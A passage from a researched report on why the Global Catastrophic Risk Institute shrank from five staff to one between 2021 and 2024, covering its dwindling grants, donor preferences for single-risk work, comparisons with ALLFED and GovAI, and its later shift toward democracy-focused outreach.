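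The 2021 comparison appears to be the last in the series, so GCRI lost a regular public reviewer just before its finances worsened.

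## Why did GCRI shrink to one person, and where does it stand now?

Four of GCRI's five team members left between December 2021 and late 2024, and GCRI replaced none of them. When the first three left, it still had enough money to operate for about a year. But the grants on public record had become much smaller, and by the end of 2022 GCRI was no longer trying to expand.

The five were Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Fitzgerald and Owe. Baum dates the peak to 2021–2022 in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), but Owe joined in 2021 and de Neufville left that December, so the team had five members for less than a year. Barrett also held his two posts in Berkeley while working for GCRI.

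| Year | Core team at mid-year | Approximate budget | New publications | People advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | $400,000 | 9 | 81 |
| 2022 | 4 | $350,000 | 9 | 54 |
| 2023 | 2 | – | 2 | 43 |
| 2024 | 2 | – | 5 | 23 |

GCRI's research output shrank less than its team did. In 2022, a team of four produced nine publications, of which four were research and the rest were short articles, forum posts and a book review. In 2024, two people produced five pieces of research, including *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey of 168 scientists on whether the virus came from wild animals or from research. Some of the 2024 work came from the larger team, however, since Owe co-wrote a paper on the value of diversity.

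### Four departures

De Neufville had worked with GCRI since 2013 and had been its director of communications since 2016. GCRI said only that he was leaving "to pursue other activities". It promoted Fitzgerald to deputy director and decided to let things settle before hiring anyone else, which would also depend on how much money it raised. GCRI still expected to grow further in 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed those plans. GCRI began publishing analysis of the nuclear risk on social media and talking to journalists, and came to think the field had too few people explaining such risks to the public. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2022), GCRI said it expected outreach to become a much larger part of its work but had not firmly decided. Its budget had fallen to about $350,000, and it had enough reserves to last through early 2024. It asked for money to continue at its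 current size, after hoping to expand in each of the previous four years.

GCRI also announced in that report that Owe was leaving, again to pursue other activities, but did not mention Fitzgerald. In January 2023, GCRI disclosed that both had left during the past month and said it regretted that its team was now entirely white men from very similar backgrounds. Only Baum and Barrett remained. GCRI later described 2023 as relatively quiet and "a year of learning and transition."

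Lack of money may still have contributed to these departures. GCRI had enough to pay everyone for the coming year, so it probably didn't have to lay anyone off, but a single year of funding offered little security to people early in their careers. Having so little in reserve also gave GCRI a reason not to replace the people who left.

Barrett had to step down as GCRI's director of research because he became a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, in late 2024. GCRI kept him on as a senior advisor, but Baum was left as the only member of the core team.

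### Smaller grants

*Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists only one grant from after 2022, $53,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2024. It also lists $200,000 from Irlam in 2022, but this appears to be the gift announced in December 2021. Irlam was still a supporter in 2023, when GCRI credited him with making its advising programme possible, but the amount he gave is not public.

The list does include one figure missing from GCRI's annual reports, the $250,000 that Irlam gave for 2020. With that gift, the gifts of known size from late 2018 to the end of 2021 total $1,387,000, or 92% of what GCRI had sought in its 2018 plan. New gifts of known size from the start of 2022 to May 2025 total only $68,000, consisting of the 2024 grant and the $15,000 that SFF recommended in the first half of 2022.

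The real fall was probably smaller. Baum describes the list as a selection of major items, and it omits both that $15,000 and the $90,000 that SFF recommended in 2019. The lack of a 2023 entry therefore doesn't show that GCRI received nothing that year.

Spending $350,000 in 2022 would have left $250,000 of the $600,000 in reserves that Larks reported. That was enough for less than nine months at the same rate, yet GCRI expected to last through early 2024. This suggests that it had either raised money from donors whose gifts aren't public or allowed for lower costs after Owe left.

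A smaller team could make the remaining money last much longer. If GCRI had paid only Baum, at the roughly $110,000 he received in 2020, $250,000 would have lasted a little over two years and the $53,000 grant nearly six months more. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Barrett and all other costs, and Baum's later pay is unknown. But it suggests how GCRI could have survived into 2025 on grants that would once have covered only a small part of its budget.

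In every annual report from 2018 to 2022, GCRI gave a budget and asked for money. In its 2024 report, it gave no budget, reserves or fundraising target, and didn't ask for donations. It probably still needed them, because its old website still had a page in November 2025 where GCRI said it depended on donations.

### Did a preference for single risks hold GCRI back?

In the 2024 report, Baum took "full responsibility" for GCRI's small size. He also blamed a "siloed environment" in which people were more interested in work on specific risks than in GCRI's work across them. He added that GCRI could have done a lot differently, but did not say what.

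The grants in his CV fit the complaint about silos. The GCRI grants total about $1.81 million, of which roughly $1.08 million was for work on AI. Irlam gave $975,000 of the AI money, starting with $15,000 in 2017 for a study of AI and geopolitics. Another $100,000 came from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme, which Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy helped fund.

Grants for projects that clearly covered several threats total at most $193,000. The Department of Homeland Security provided $135,000 of this for studies of catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. The rest came from the Global Challenges Foundation, and part of it was for work on nuclear war alone. All these grants date from 2016 or earlier. After that, GCRI's work on multiple risks seems to have depended on grants that weren't tied to a project, mainly through SFF.

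This evidence is limited because the list shows only the grants GCRI won, not all the ones it applied for. A think tank that succeeds with AI proposals has good reason to write more of them.

Even a donor interested in all these risks may support specialised projects. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks in general. As examples of its research grants in 2025, it names work on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun and support for journalism about AI, each of which concerns a single risk. These are only examples, but they show that a fund covering many risks may not be likely to support an organisation that does the same.

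The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a partial counterexample, because its work on food would be useful after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. ALLFED (2022) reported receiving $1,154,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021. Baum's CV lists $257,000 for GCRI under 2021, from the same donor through the same process.

So Tallinn was willing to pay for work that would help in several kinds of catastrophe. But ALLFED had a specific solution to develop, while GCRI mostly offered analysis and advice. That difference may have mattered more than the number of risks each covered, though SFF has published no reasons for either decision.

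ALLFED called Tallinn's gift a major reason it could survive the loss of another donor. The philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency company FTX had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, including ALLFED's, before FTX collapsed in November 2022. GCRI recorded no FTX grant in its 2022 report, so it probably lost no income directly, but it may have faced more competition for the remaining donors.

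Baum's explanation also doesn't fit the timing. He had made the same complaint about single-risk funding in 2018, and GCRI's budget then nearly tripled in three years. Funders' preference for single-risk work may explain why GCRI never became large, but not, by itself, why it grew until 2021 and then shrank. The departures and the smaller grants explain that better.

The complaint also doesn't explain why GCRI didn't grow as an AI governance organisation. It published several papers on the subject in 2021, and its largest known donor wanted it to work on AI. By contrast, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a specialist research organisation about ten years old, has been expanding. GovAI (2025) reported its largest-ever group of year-long visitors, a new London office and plans for a bigger presence in Washington.

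GCRI was turning to other topics when public interest in AI surged. It described its research in 2022 as heavily focused on AI, but none of the nine publications it listed that year was mainly about AI, and its new outreach concentrated on Ukraine. It noticed the growing demand. In 2023 it called AI "a hot topic in the policy world", and about half the people in its advising programme wanted careers in AI governance. Specialising in AI might have brought in more money, but GCRI would have had to give up much of the cross-risk work it was founded to do.

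### After the decision to continue

GCRI considered disbanding in 2024. Baum decided against it because he still saw a need for an independent institute that compares global catastrophic risks and studies how they interact, since work to reduce one risk can increase another. He also thought a very small organisation could change direction more easily. He spent much of the year preparing changes, some of which he said he should have made long before, and expected the results to show in 2025.

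Visible changes included a new website, launched by May 2025, and a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk, seven of which appeared between April 2025 and July 2026. In *Greetings*, Baum (2026) argued that experts who advise officials directly, as he had done for much of his career, leave ordinary citizens out of policymaking. He now wants experts to help citizens organise and campaign. This is a considerable change for GCRI, which had based its 2018 appeal partly on its position between researchers and decision-makers.

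GCRI still works on other subjects. In March 2026 it published a collection of articles by outside experts on world peace, and Baum has continued to write about AI, nuclear war and the ethics of space. The advising programme also seems to have continued. Baum says it has had more than 300 participants over seven years, which would take it from its start in 2019 to 2025.

It is unclear who pays for this work. The last confirmed grant is the $53,000 in 2024, and the articles on democracy cover a very different subject from the AI projects that Irlam funded.

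It is also not certain that SEE still sponsors GCRI. GCRI still described itself as a project of SEE on its old website in November 2025, but the same page listed no annual report later than 2023, so it was probably already out of date. There is no sign that GCRI has changed sponsors or closed. Baum still described himself as executive director in July 2026, and his latest known work at GCRI is a report on militaries and catastrophic risk dated August 2026. He wrote it with four colleagues who have backgrounds in military affairs and international security, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them has joined GCRI's staff.
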